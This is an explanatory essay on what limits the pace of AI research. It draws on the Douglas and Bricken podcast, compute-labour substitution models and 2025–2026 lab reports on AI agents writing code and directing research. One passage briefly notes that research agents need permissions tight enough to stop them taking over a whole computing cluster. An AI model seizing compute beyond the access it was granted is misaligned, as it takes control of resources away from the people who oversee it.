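# Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken on what limits the pace of AI research

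## What Douglas and Bricken said in March 2024

Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic improve their AI models mostly by experiment. A researcher thinks of a change to a model's design, data or training method, trains one model with the change and one without, and compares them. This takes ideas, people who can tell which ideas are worth testing, and engineering labour to write, run and debug the code. It also takes research compute, the computing power a lab spends on experiments rather than on final training runs or serving its users. How much a lab gains from hiring another programmer or buying another thousand chips depends on which of these runs short first. So does how much faster research would go if AI systems took over the programming.

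In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024), a Dwarkesh Podcast episode of more than three hours released on 28 March, the two researchers gave an unusually concrete account of what limits the pace of AI research. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked about the "intelligence explosion", a scenario in which AI systems do AI research and build better AI systems, which speed up the research further. Economists had built the existing models of this process, but Patel thought it better to ask people who do the research what a thousand copies of them could get done.

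Sholto Douglas then worked on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. When Patel asked him to describe a working day, Douglas first warned that he had mainly worked on inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers. He helped design models that would run fast and cheaply, and had done some work on pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. His account of how researchers find improvements therefore comes partly from observing others closely. Trenton Bricken worked at Anthropic on interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. His team had five people when he joined, and he pointed out that his work did not make models more capable. The difference between training a very large model at a very large company and studying models in a small group partly explains why they named different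 shortages.

### The research loop

Douglas described research as a cycle that starts from a known weakness in current models, because he thought good research works backwards from the problem. Possible fixes are plentiful, and many of his colleagues kept long lists of things they wanted to try. Choosing among them is hard because there is little evidence for any one idea at that stage. Research taste is the ability to judge, on incomplete evidence, which problems and experiments are worth pursuing.

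Next the researcher tests the chosen idea on a small model, then on larger ones. A model's size is measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and its quality by its loss, the error it makes in predicting text. The losses of a series of models, plotted against size or computing power, often lie along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Douglas pointed to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which shows the results of smaller runs along such a curve leading to the final model. The researcher extends the curve and decides whether the idea justifies a bigger run.

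Often an idea doesn't work when it is tested, and somebody has to find out why. The code may have a bug, a setting may be off, or the idea may be wrong. Douglas thought most people would be surprised by how much of the work this takes up. He called it probably the most complex part, because nobody understands the models well enough to do more than guess at a cause and design an experiment that might confirm it. He said software engineering was "a little bit" of the barrier, because a code base that serves many researchers grows complicated and a person working alone moves faster. He had heard that Alec Radford, who did much of OpenAI's pioneering work, mostly used a Jupyter notebook (an interactive page for trying out code) and left it to someone else to turn the results into production software.

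Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, gave rough durations for the same loop in February 2025. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, Shazeer said he would ideally wake up with an idea, code it and see first results within a day. He thought this was achievable at small scale, and Dean added that a small run might take an hour or two. Promising changes then go through larger tests one by one before the team combines them. Shazeer estimated that changes fail to work well together about half the time. He also said that experiments at the largest scale do not speed up at all; a lab gets one run, and its best people study the results.

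### Why small experiments mislead

The loop is weakest at the step from small models to large ones. Douglas said that "things which can help at smaller scales can actually hurt at larger scales". He gave no example, but researchers have published several since.

*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments that varied how many times a model reads the same limited body of text. With data derived from Wikipedia, a model of 35 million parameters had a lower loss after 36 passes than after 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 passes gave the lower loss, by 0.139 nats (a common unit of loss). A likely reason is that a larger model memorises repeated text sooner. A researcher who had tested only the smaller model would have chosen the wrong number of passes for the larger one.

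A gain can also shrink as models grow without reversing. Training begins from random parameter values, and *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that starting from smaller values cut the loss by about 0.05 in a model of 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. Most teams would have dropped the idea based on that trend alone. The researchers instead did the kind of diagnostic work that Douglas described, and traced the shrinking gain to two causes in the architecture. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals passing through the network, was masking the difference once those signals became small, and the model tended to concentrate its attention on the first token, or word fragment, of a text. When the researchers removed both obstacles, the gain came back.

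Sometimes the test itself is misleading, so a lab that trusts its small runs too much will keep bad ideas and discard good ones. The AI company MiniMax tried replacing part of its models' attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others in a text, with a version that needs less computation. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun recounts that small models with this mixed design matched the standard one on the usual benchmarks, but larger ones were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. Small runs can also understate a benefit. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) examines Canon layers, a light addition that passes information between neighbouring tokens. Their benefit was barely visible in a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, but at 8 billion parameters they reduced the training text needed by about 30 per cent.

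Some changes behave differently. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer used compute 7.9 times as efficiently at a modest loss target and 29 times as efficiently at a more demanding one, so small tests understated its value. The choice between two common optimisers, the procedures that adjust the parameters during training, made about the same difference at every scale tested.

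Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute much of the trouble to poor tuning. Before training, a researcher has to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of each training step. Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly drawn configurations came close to the best result, against 28.1 per cent at 134 million, so the result of trying a handful of settings on a tiny model depends mostly on luck. The team found no scaling law with 4 configurations at each size, a rough one with 64 and an accurate one with 256. The extra search takes relatively little compute, because a single run at a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs at 4 million. The team also applied the method to an old dispute over where to place the transformer's normalisation layers, which had taken the field nearly three years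 to settle. They recovered the accepted answer with the compute needed for a few runs at a billion parameters.

This corrects Douglas, but only in part. The fitted laws predicted well across roughly one order of magnitude, but beyond that, small sampling errors grew large. The team's biggest test model had 268 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial flagship. The method covers changes to the model but not to the data. For data, *DataDecide* (2025) found that ranking recipes by their results at one small size is a strong guide to their ranking at a larger size, even though the trend lines cross frequently. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that small runs, however good, cannot establish by themselves that their results carry over, so checking requires training the larger model.

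Labs keep paying for large runs even when their researchers are short of compute. Patel asked Douglas whether, if compute holds research back, a lab should move more of it from big training runs to experiments. Douglas replied that every pretraining team has to strike that balance, and that big runs yield information that nothing else does. A team that kept refining small models might become very efficient at small scale and discover too late that its work no longer led to large ones.

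### Speed and selection

Within these limits, Douglas thought speed mattered a great deal. The best researchers he had seen could all try experiments extremely fast. "Cycle time separates people," he said. He meant the time from having an idea to getting a result one can interpret, and he was talking about smaller-scale experiments, which fits Shazeer's remark that the largest experiments do not speed up. Cycle time differs from experiment throughput, the number of informative experiments a person or team completes in a given time. A researcher with slow runs can raise throughput by pursuing several lines of work at once, as Douglas said people often do, but each answer still takes as long and the researcher's attention is split.

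Douglas considered ruthless prioritisation equally important. In his experience, less effective researchers look for places to use the tools of one academic field, while effective ones work directly on what is going wrong and borrow from reinforcement learning, optimisation theory or computer systems as needed. Bricken had just made a similar point about interpretability, where the team had more ideas than it could test and needed people who could run an experiment, interpret the result, move on to the next and keep to the highest priorities. These are impressions of colleagues, not measurements. A researcher may look fast because of better tools, a larger share of the chips, or a knack for picking questions that a small test can answer.

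In the two men's second interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, released in May 2025, Douglas said that about 5 per cent of the ideas of Shazeer, one of the most admired designers of model architectures, work. At that rate, a success takes twenty attempts on average. The average wait halves if each attempt takes half as long or if twice as many attempts succeed. A fast researcher can therefore make up for some lapses in taste, as long as the lab has the compute to run every attempt.

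Bricken's own argument about speed depends on the same condition, that finished code doesn't have to wait for chips before the experiment can run. He reasoned that faster engineering would let him run more experiments, which would bring faster progress, and that these gains would compound. Patel asked if this would set off an intelligence explosion. Bricken said no, it would accelerate research.

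Bricken also said that machine learning is so empirical that the research community in effect performs a greedy evolutionary search over possible designs, where "greedy" means keeping whatever scores best at the moment. Patel later concluded that more people entering the field should mean faster progress, and Bricken agreed, because there would be more recombination of ideas and more attempts. A trial costs a lab money and computing time, and the paring-down that Douglas described happens before the lab spends either. Taken strictly, the comparison with evolution leaves little room for such taste, because mutations are random.

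### Where they disagreed

About 48 minutes in, Patel asked what an AI agent would have to do to speed up their research, and whether giving someone like Radford many tireless programming assistants would be enough. Douglas asked in reply why labs couldn't just add hundreds or thousands of people to their research teams if programming help were so valuable, since such people exist. In the transcript Dwarkesh Podcast published, he concludes that Gemini was then limited less by "the sheer engineering work" than by compute "to run and get signal" and by taste.

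Bricken cut in, "For the Gemini team." He said the interpretability team very much wanted to keep hiring talented engineers, and that the shortage of them was a big bottleneck.

Douglas did not dispute this, and granted that more people are obviously better. He wondered how Google, with about 180,000 to 200,000 employees, could put its many excellent software engineers to work on Gemini, and called that a very complex organisational problem.

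Economists call two inputs complements if a shortage of one limits how much more of the other can help, and substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. Douglas treated engineers and compute as complements. In his view, past a certain point, extra programmers write experiments that nobody has the chips to run. His evidence is weaker than this claim, because a team can fail to absorb a thousand engineers either when compute is short or when that many people working in one code base get in each other's way. Douglas had described the second problem a few minutes earlier.

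Bricken had already given a reason why his team might be different. Interpretability was at such an early stage, he said, that everything had to be free of bugs, and when a result looked wrong somebody had to list all the possible causes and work through them. His example was layer normalisation again. To learn what an internal feature of a model does, a researcher can turn it up strongly and watch the output change, but must keep track of whether the calculation includes the normalisation step. Such work takes up skilled researchers' time. It probably also needs less compute per question than Gemini's research did, since a team that studies an existing model need not pretrain a new one for every test, though neither man compared the two compute budgets.

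Patel then asked Douglas how much more effective he would be with ten times as many H100s, the Nvidia chips that most labs were using. Douglas asked instead for the chips his own employer makes. His offhand guess, which covered only the Gemini programme, was that it would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute or something like that". Patel replied: "Elasticity of 0.5. Wait, that's insane." Elasticity to compute is the percentage rise in the pace of progress for a one per cent rise in compute, and by that definition Douglas's numbers imply a figure higher than Patel's. Douglas did not correct him and said only that more compute would convert directly into progress.

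### "Engineering over ideas"

Both Douglas and Bricken said the difficulty was choosing among ideas, not coming up with them, and Douglas considered it one of the main things holding Gemini back. He ranked engineering below compute and taste. People often summarize the episode as saying that engineering matters more than ideas, and Bricken comes closest to that claim. He recalled that when he joined the interpretability team, it had many ideas and needed to execute them. But he qualified the point both times he made it. He said of the "engineering" skill his team needed that "a lot of it is research", and that his own contribution was not all engineering, because it included having a hunch about why an experiment had failed and opening up the model to check.

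The conversation also doesn't support the slogan's division of labour between engineering and research. Labs do advertise separate jobs for research engineers, who mainly build systems and run experiments, and research scientists, who mainly choose questions, design studies and interpret results. But the researchers Douglas considered best were good engineers who understood the hardware, and he also praised them for picking the right problem.

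## The debate over compute, labour and ideas, 2024 to 2025

In the 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast episode, Douglas guessed that ten times the compute would make Gemini progress five times faster. Patel called that an elasticity of 0.5, and may have divided five by ten to get it. With a constant elasticity e, multiplying compute by 10 multiplies the pace of progress by 10^e, so Douglas's guess gives e = ln 5 / ln 10, or about 0.70. An elasticity of 0.5 would make progress about 3.2 times faster.

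Both figures describe a lab that gets more chips and keeps the same staff. In the intelligence explosion Patel was asking about, AI systems instead supply a huge amount of research labour while the stock of chips stays roughly the same. How much progress would speed up in that case depends on how well labour can substitute for compute, which we can't work out from Douglas's number alone.

### A ceiling on what labour can do

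In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of that research group laid out the sceptics' case with a standard formula from economics:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is research compute and L is research labour, and all three start at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The exponent r sets how easily one can replace the other. Compute and labour are substitutes when r is above zero and complements when it is below zero.

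In Davidson's main example, a is 0.5 and r is −0.2. If compute stays at 1 while labour grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero and the bracket shrinks towards 0.5. Raising 0.5 to the power 1/r, which is −5, gives 32. The lab's software therefore never improves more than about 32 times as fast as it did at the start, however many AI researchers the lab adds.

Epoch AI, another research group, had cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to an r of −0.4, which implies a ceiling of about 6. The economic estimates Davidson had heard of ranged from −1.2 to −0.15, implying ceilings between roughly 2 and 100.

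Davidson gave compute and labour equal weights throughout. With those weights and an r of −0.2, ten times the compute would make progress about 2.8 times as fast, compared with Douglas's five. To match Douglas at the same r, the weight on compute, a, has to satisfy 5^−0.2 = a × 10^−0.2 + (1 − a), which gives about 0.75. If compute matters that much, the ceiling on how far extra labour can speed up progress without more compute falls to about 4.3 times.

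This is only an illustration, because it rests on an offhand remark. The choice of r also drives much of the result:

| r | Ceiling with a = 0.5 | a that fits Douglas's guess | Ceiling with that a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 0.79 | 1.8 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 0.75 | 4.3 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 0.72 | 26 |
| 0 | none | 0.70 | none |

The ceiling also depends on the guess itself, and if Douglas had said 3.2 times instead of five, it would be about 19 at an r of −0.2. His guess was also about the whole Gemini programme, which could use ten times the chips to train bigger models as well as to run more experiments, while Y covers only better software. If part of his fivefold gain came from bigger models, the fitted weight on compute is too high and the ceiling too low.

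Another problem is that L combines programming, research taste and the diagnosis of failed experiments, which Douglas and Bricken treated separately. A lab that automated only the programming could be held back by a lack of research taste long before it reached any of these ceilings.

### Davidson's doubts

Davidson did not believe ceilings this low apply to AI research. Economists typically estimate r in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Most estimates also cover short periods. Over longer periods r is closer to zero, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have plenty of. Davidson thought fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

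The estimates also leave out the effect of workers getting smarter. Davidson cited a then-unpublished survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab went from the level of its median researcher to that of its best. Their median guess was six times faster.

His other arguments concern AI research itself. Compute matters because researchers need it to run experiments, but as algorithms improve, the same chips can train more models of a given ability. The number of experiments can therefore grow even when the number of chips doesn't. Davidson also addressed the possible objection that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. He replied that the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, so the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, and that this has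 not slowed algorithmic progress.

He seems to have given the most weight to the argument that a lab can make progress if just one of several routes works. It might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, or build better software around models it already has. A shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked all of these routes.

Davidson also found the implied ceilings too low. He thought a ceiling below 10 was implausible and doubted any below 30. He based this on thinking through what a lab could do with unlimited labour and on talking to AI researchers, so it is an informed intuition, much like Douglas's guess. The two intuitions are compatible only if r is very close to zero. If the parameter a is fitted to Douglas's guess, a ceiling of 30 requires an r just above −0.1.

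He settled on an *r* between −0.2 and 0 and concluded that compute was unlikely to stop an intelligence explosion in its early stages. I would put more weight than he did on the choice of *a*.

 

With an r of −0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up progress by a factor of 6 under equal weights, but only 2.3 under the weight that fits Douglas's guess. Davidson himself concluded that there was a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI could raise effective training compute (which counts more efficient algorithms as extra compute) by a factor of 100,000 in under a year without new hardware.

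### What the labs' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the trade-off from data on AI labs. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

Their method assumes that a lab minimises its research costs, and so uses more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r) in the formula above, measures how strongly the lab responds. Compute and labour are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

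The baseline estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes and removes the ceiling. Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments it could support, calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate dropped to −0.10. Theory rules out a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

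The answer reverses when the price is measured per frontier-scale experiment instead of per unit of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, yet labs devoted a growing share of their research spending to it, which is how buyers treat a good substitute. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, labs were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they can't easily manage without it.

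Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, and they warned that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of compute. They described the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold for complements, and corresponds to an r of about −0.12.

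Whitfill and Wu showed that if compute and labour are complements, progress on fixed hardware can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier, which they considered fairly implausible. The likelihood of an intelligence explosion therefore depends heavily on which of the two versions is right, and so on whether researchers really need experiments at frontier scale.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

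That question came up in a debate about three imaginary companies. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), gave each company the same total amount of compute but very different amounts of labour:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
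| Their quality | Median at a frontier lab | Typical of a fast-growing frontier lab | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a future AI lab. AutomatedCorp is the same lab after automating its research, with AI workers who think 50 times faster than people. Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, guessed that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. He reasoned that if losing that much labour slows research tenfold, gaining at least as much should speed it up by a similar factor. His best guess was that automation would make AutomatedCorp's research 20 times faster.

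Greenblatt himself pointed out that the argument's weak point is its symmetry. A farm would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of its usual water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. He doubted that AI research was so finely balanced, because the field's compute had grown more than ten-millionfold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, without either input becoming useless.

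In the discussion on LessWrong, an online forum, one commenter objected that this addressed the wrong constraint. The commenter suggested that the scarce input might be near-frontier experiments, whose number had not grown along with compute. Another commenter supported this by quoting Douglas at length from the March 2024 transcript, including his warning about changes that help small models but hurt large ones, and his case for continuing to do big runs. This second commenter concluded that labs have to test ideas close to the scale they care about, and guessed that this usually meant within a factor of 100 of the final run's compute, but admitted having no first-hand evidence for that number.

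Douglas was explaining why small experiments are imperfect evidence, which is a weaker claim than saying they can't replace large ones. In the same answer, he said that the trend had held really well for some architectures and some changes.

A commenter on LessWrong replied that a strong version of the argument would imply that nearly all past progress is irrelevant to much larger future models. Yet many discoveries made with small models did carry over, and researchers still use transformers, batch normalisation (a way of stabilising training) and mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of a model for each token. The commenter who had quoted Douglas accepted this, but thought that continued gains require ever more resources.

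Some discoveries may be impossible to make with small models. One participant asked whether any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, could have led to tool use or reasoning models. Models that weak might fail at everything, so good and bad methods would look the same. Greenblatt's side suggested getting around this by aiming for a smaller final model and running many experiments near that size. By one rough estimate, using a thousandth of the training compute would set a lab back a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which a lab that had become many times faster could make up.

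If the most valuable algorithms help mainly in large models, a lab with fixed compute could discover them and still miss much of the gain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale. A commenter in its LessWrong discussion thought that large runs had helped to verify such advances but weren't clearly essential, since careful analysis of how results change with scale could probably have done the same. Lourie and colleagues later found results consistent with this over modest jumps in size.

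### Working in parallel and checking the results

Even with unlimited chips, some research has to happen in order. Two teams doing the same work produce one discovery between them, as Phil Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell argues that standard growth models ignore this limit, since they let progress go arbitrarily fast given enough researchers.

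Experiments also have what he called serial depth, meaning that some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips can therefore let a lab run more experiments in a given period without shortening the time each one takes.

Trammell did not claim that this would prevent an intelligence explosion. If methods for coordinating AI researchers improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion may come later, or progress may settle at a faster but steady rate. He suggested giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem to see when they start duplicating each other's work. Douglas had raised a similar problem with human workers when he wondered how Google could use its many thousands of software engineers on Gemini.

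By the time Douglas and Bricken returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025, Douglas had joined Anthropic and was working on reinforcement learning. Bricken said his team was still short of people, although it had grown sixfold since he joined. He was mentoring one project in a company fellowship programme and had five that he wanted somebody to take on.

After mentioning Noam Shazeer's 5 per cent hit rate, Douglas said he thought an AI that could implement ideas completely would make an enormous difference, even if its intuition for model design fell short of Shazeer's. This was because speeding up Shazeer 100 times would be "kind of wild". Patel pointed out that Shazeer presumably didn't have the compute to try all his ideas.

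Bricken instead expected human verification to become the bottleneck. He predicted that people would soon launch a hundred agents at once, and that answers would become easy to produce but harder for humans to check. Ideally, he said, an automatic test would score the results. Without one, a finding that 20 of the 100 agents reached independently would be more likely to be true. But copies of one model have highly correlated biases, according to Trammell's article, so the 20 agents may all have made the same mistake.

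Bricken also mentioned more mundane obstacles. An agent might need a chip for its experiment, or permissions tight enough to stop it taking over a whole computing cluster. Somebody has to build the systems that provide these, so engineering labour would remain useful for a while even if agents wrote most of the experimental code.

### Are ideas really plentiful?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-authored AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, challenged the premise that everyone already has enough ideas. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, released in November 2025, he said that the rush to build bigger models had led everyone to do the same thing, leaving "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He saw some truth in the Silicon Valley saying that ideas are cheap and execution is everything, but he also agreed with someone on Twitter who had asked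 why, if ideas are so cheap, nobody was having any.

He listed ideas as one bottleneck, alongside the ability to bring them to life, which "might be compute but also engineering". In the 1990s, he said, researchers had good ideas, but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly. He thought researchers now had enough compute that proving an idea might not take much more. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he estimated were equivalent to about two of today's.

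Patel objected that the transformer became famous only after people had validated it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company with 50 ideas would know which was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had enough compute to find out, because its larger rivals use much of theirs to serve customers and split the rest among many projects. He has an obvious interest in this being true. His company had raised $3 billion in total, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

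Sutskever and Douglas seem to mean different things by "idea". Douglas described long lists of ideas, which are mostly candidate changes to a system that already works. A researcher can test one, see whether the loss goes down, and move on to the next. Sutskever was talking about new directions, such as finding out why models generalise so much worse than people do, and a lab with hundreds of candidate changes to test could still have no ideas of this kind.

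They agree more than the quotations suggest. Sutskever said that compute becomes one of the big differentiators when everyone works within the same paradigm, which describes Gemini in 2024 fairly well. Both also consider judgement scarce. Sutskever described his research taste as a sense of beauty and simplicity, partly inspired by the brain, that supports a belief about how things ought to work. Such a belief keeps a researcher going when an experiment fails, because the cause may be a bug and the researcher can't tell from the data alone whether to keep debugging or give up.

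They would probably disagree about how much a faster research loop can achieve. More attempts help if the right idea is on the list of things to try, or close to something on it. Sutskever expected diminishing returns when Patel asked him what a lab would gain from many copies of him, because "people who think differently" are more useful than duplicates. His ideas about generalisation might have made a good test case, but he declined to describe them, so nobody outside his company can tell how much compute they would need.

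## What happened when AI took over much of the engineering, 2025 to 2026

When Douglas and Bricken first disagreed, people still wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code. By May 2026 AI wrote most of it, and OpenAI's researchers spent their days working with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs largely on their own. This was a rough natural experiment, because engineering labour became much more plentiful and the next shortage limiting research should have become easier to see. But the labs were also buying chips, hiring people and changing how they trained models, which makes the results harder to interpret.

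The benefit of faster coding depends on how much of the work was coding. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if one part of a process takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

Suppose a team takes ten days to get from an idea to a result and spends six of them on code. If AI agents make coding ten times faster, those six days shrink to 0.6, the cycle takes 4.6 days, and the team is 2.2 times as fast. Another team spends only two of its ten days on code and the rest waiting for training runs and working out what the results mean. The same agents cut its cycle to 8.2 days, which makes it 1.2 times as fast. Even instant coding would make the two teams only 2.5 and 1.25 times as fast.

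These figures are invented; neither Douglas nor Bricken gave any. But if Bricken's interpretability team spent most of its time on code and Gemini's researchers didn't, both men were right about their own teams. Once the coding-heavy team codes ten times faster, though, coding takes up only 13 per cent of its research cycle, and more engineering help does little to shorten that cycle.

The law assumes that every cycle needs the same mix of work, which makes coding and everything else perfect complements in Davidson's production function. But researchers can change the mix, for instance by taking on projects that need a lot of code and little else, and this affects how to interpret the labs' numbers.

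### More code than people can check

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's code base in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The essay says this eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

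Amdahl's law gives another reason for caution. If each project needed the same amount of code and the same amount of other work as before, engineers could produce eight times as much code only if coding had previously filled at least 87.5 per cent of their time, which seems high. Some of the extra code probably went into jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic is unlikely to have spent that much of an engineer's time on them without Claude.

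Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the gain for each researcher from the eightfold figure. In a July 2026 note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, he considered two cases. If code and other work are strong complements, coding must have become at least 23 times faster, and researchers moved the time they saved to other bottlenecks. If extra code is valuable even without more of the other work, a much smaller speed-up explains the same rise. Kwa thought the gain was plausibly more than twofold in either case, but noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. The argument also assumes that people write only code that is worth their time, which is less certain when code takes almost no effort to produce.

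Anthropic also surveyed its research teams in March 2026, and 130 people estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, a new Claude model, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which avoids one problem with counting lines, but it relies on accurate guesses. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. When METR (2026) presented its own survey, it warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

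The essay is more useful on the next bottleneck, which was human review. It emerged as engineers produced more code, much as Bricken had predicted in 2025. Anthropic responded by having Claude review code as well, and estimated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Checking whether code runs properly may therefore come to take little human effort too.

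Checking whether the science is right looks harder. The Decoder describes case studies in which agents modernised research software. One genomics program they rewrote ran 59.6 times faster than the established tool, but across the studies the agents could not reliably judge whether their own work was scientifically correct.

Staff at Anthropic also came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue. Douglas and Bricken had described a surplus of ideas before agents existed, and agents seem to have enlarged it. According to the essay, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources", which determine how fast a lab can run experiments and how many it can run at once. This is close to Bricken's view of research, but it doesn't settle his disagreement with Douglas, because "tools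 and resources" covers both good engineering and a large supply of chips.

### Can agents judge what to do next?

In September 2026, Anthropic published newer figures on who directs the work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work in August, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

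To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The result is an estimate by the company's own AI of how much of the work AI does. It doesn't show how much faster the work goes, or whether the 26 per cent includes the decisions that matter most.

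*When AI builds itself* describes a more direct test of judgement. Anthropic took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked a moment in each when the researcher took an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher in 51 per cent of the 129 cases, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so in 64 per cent.

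This test puts the humans at a disadvantage because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly. Anthropic also ran the same test on 127 moments when the human's next move was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 per cent of those.

If all of a researcher's decisions were like those in one or the other of these two sets, a model that won 64 per cent of the bad moments and 20 per cent of the good ones would win half of all decisions only if about 68 per cent of the moments were bad. Few researchers go wrong that often. A lab could still gain a lot by using the model for second opinions, but somebody would need the research taste to know when to take its advice.

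The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence than either number alone, because every model was tested on the same moments. But the test covers decisions within an investigation that somebody had already chosen to start. Douglas was mainly talking about choosing which ideas from a long list to investigate.

In April 2026 Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents run a whole project on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings and closed 97 per cent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute.

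At roughly $22 an hour that is cheap research, but the agents used about 800 hours, ten times what two people working ordinary hours put in over a week. The agents may have had better ideas, or they may have won by trying many more. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which gave the agents an automatic check on every attempt, the condition Bricken had called ideal. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Small experiments have long had this problem, and faster search makes it more serious because agents can find many more methods that work only in the setting where they were tested.

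### Experiments, chips and people

OpenAI's data bear more directly on compute. *Research acceleration*, a report OpenAI published in September 2026, states that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Experiments per active experimenter had also reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025.

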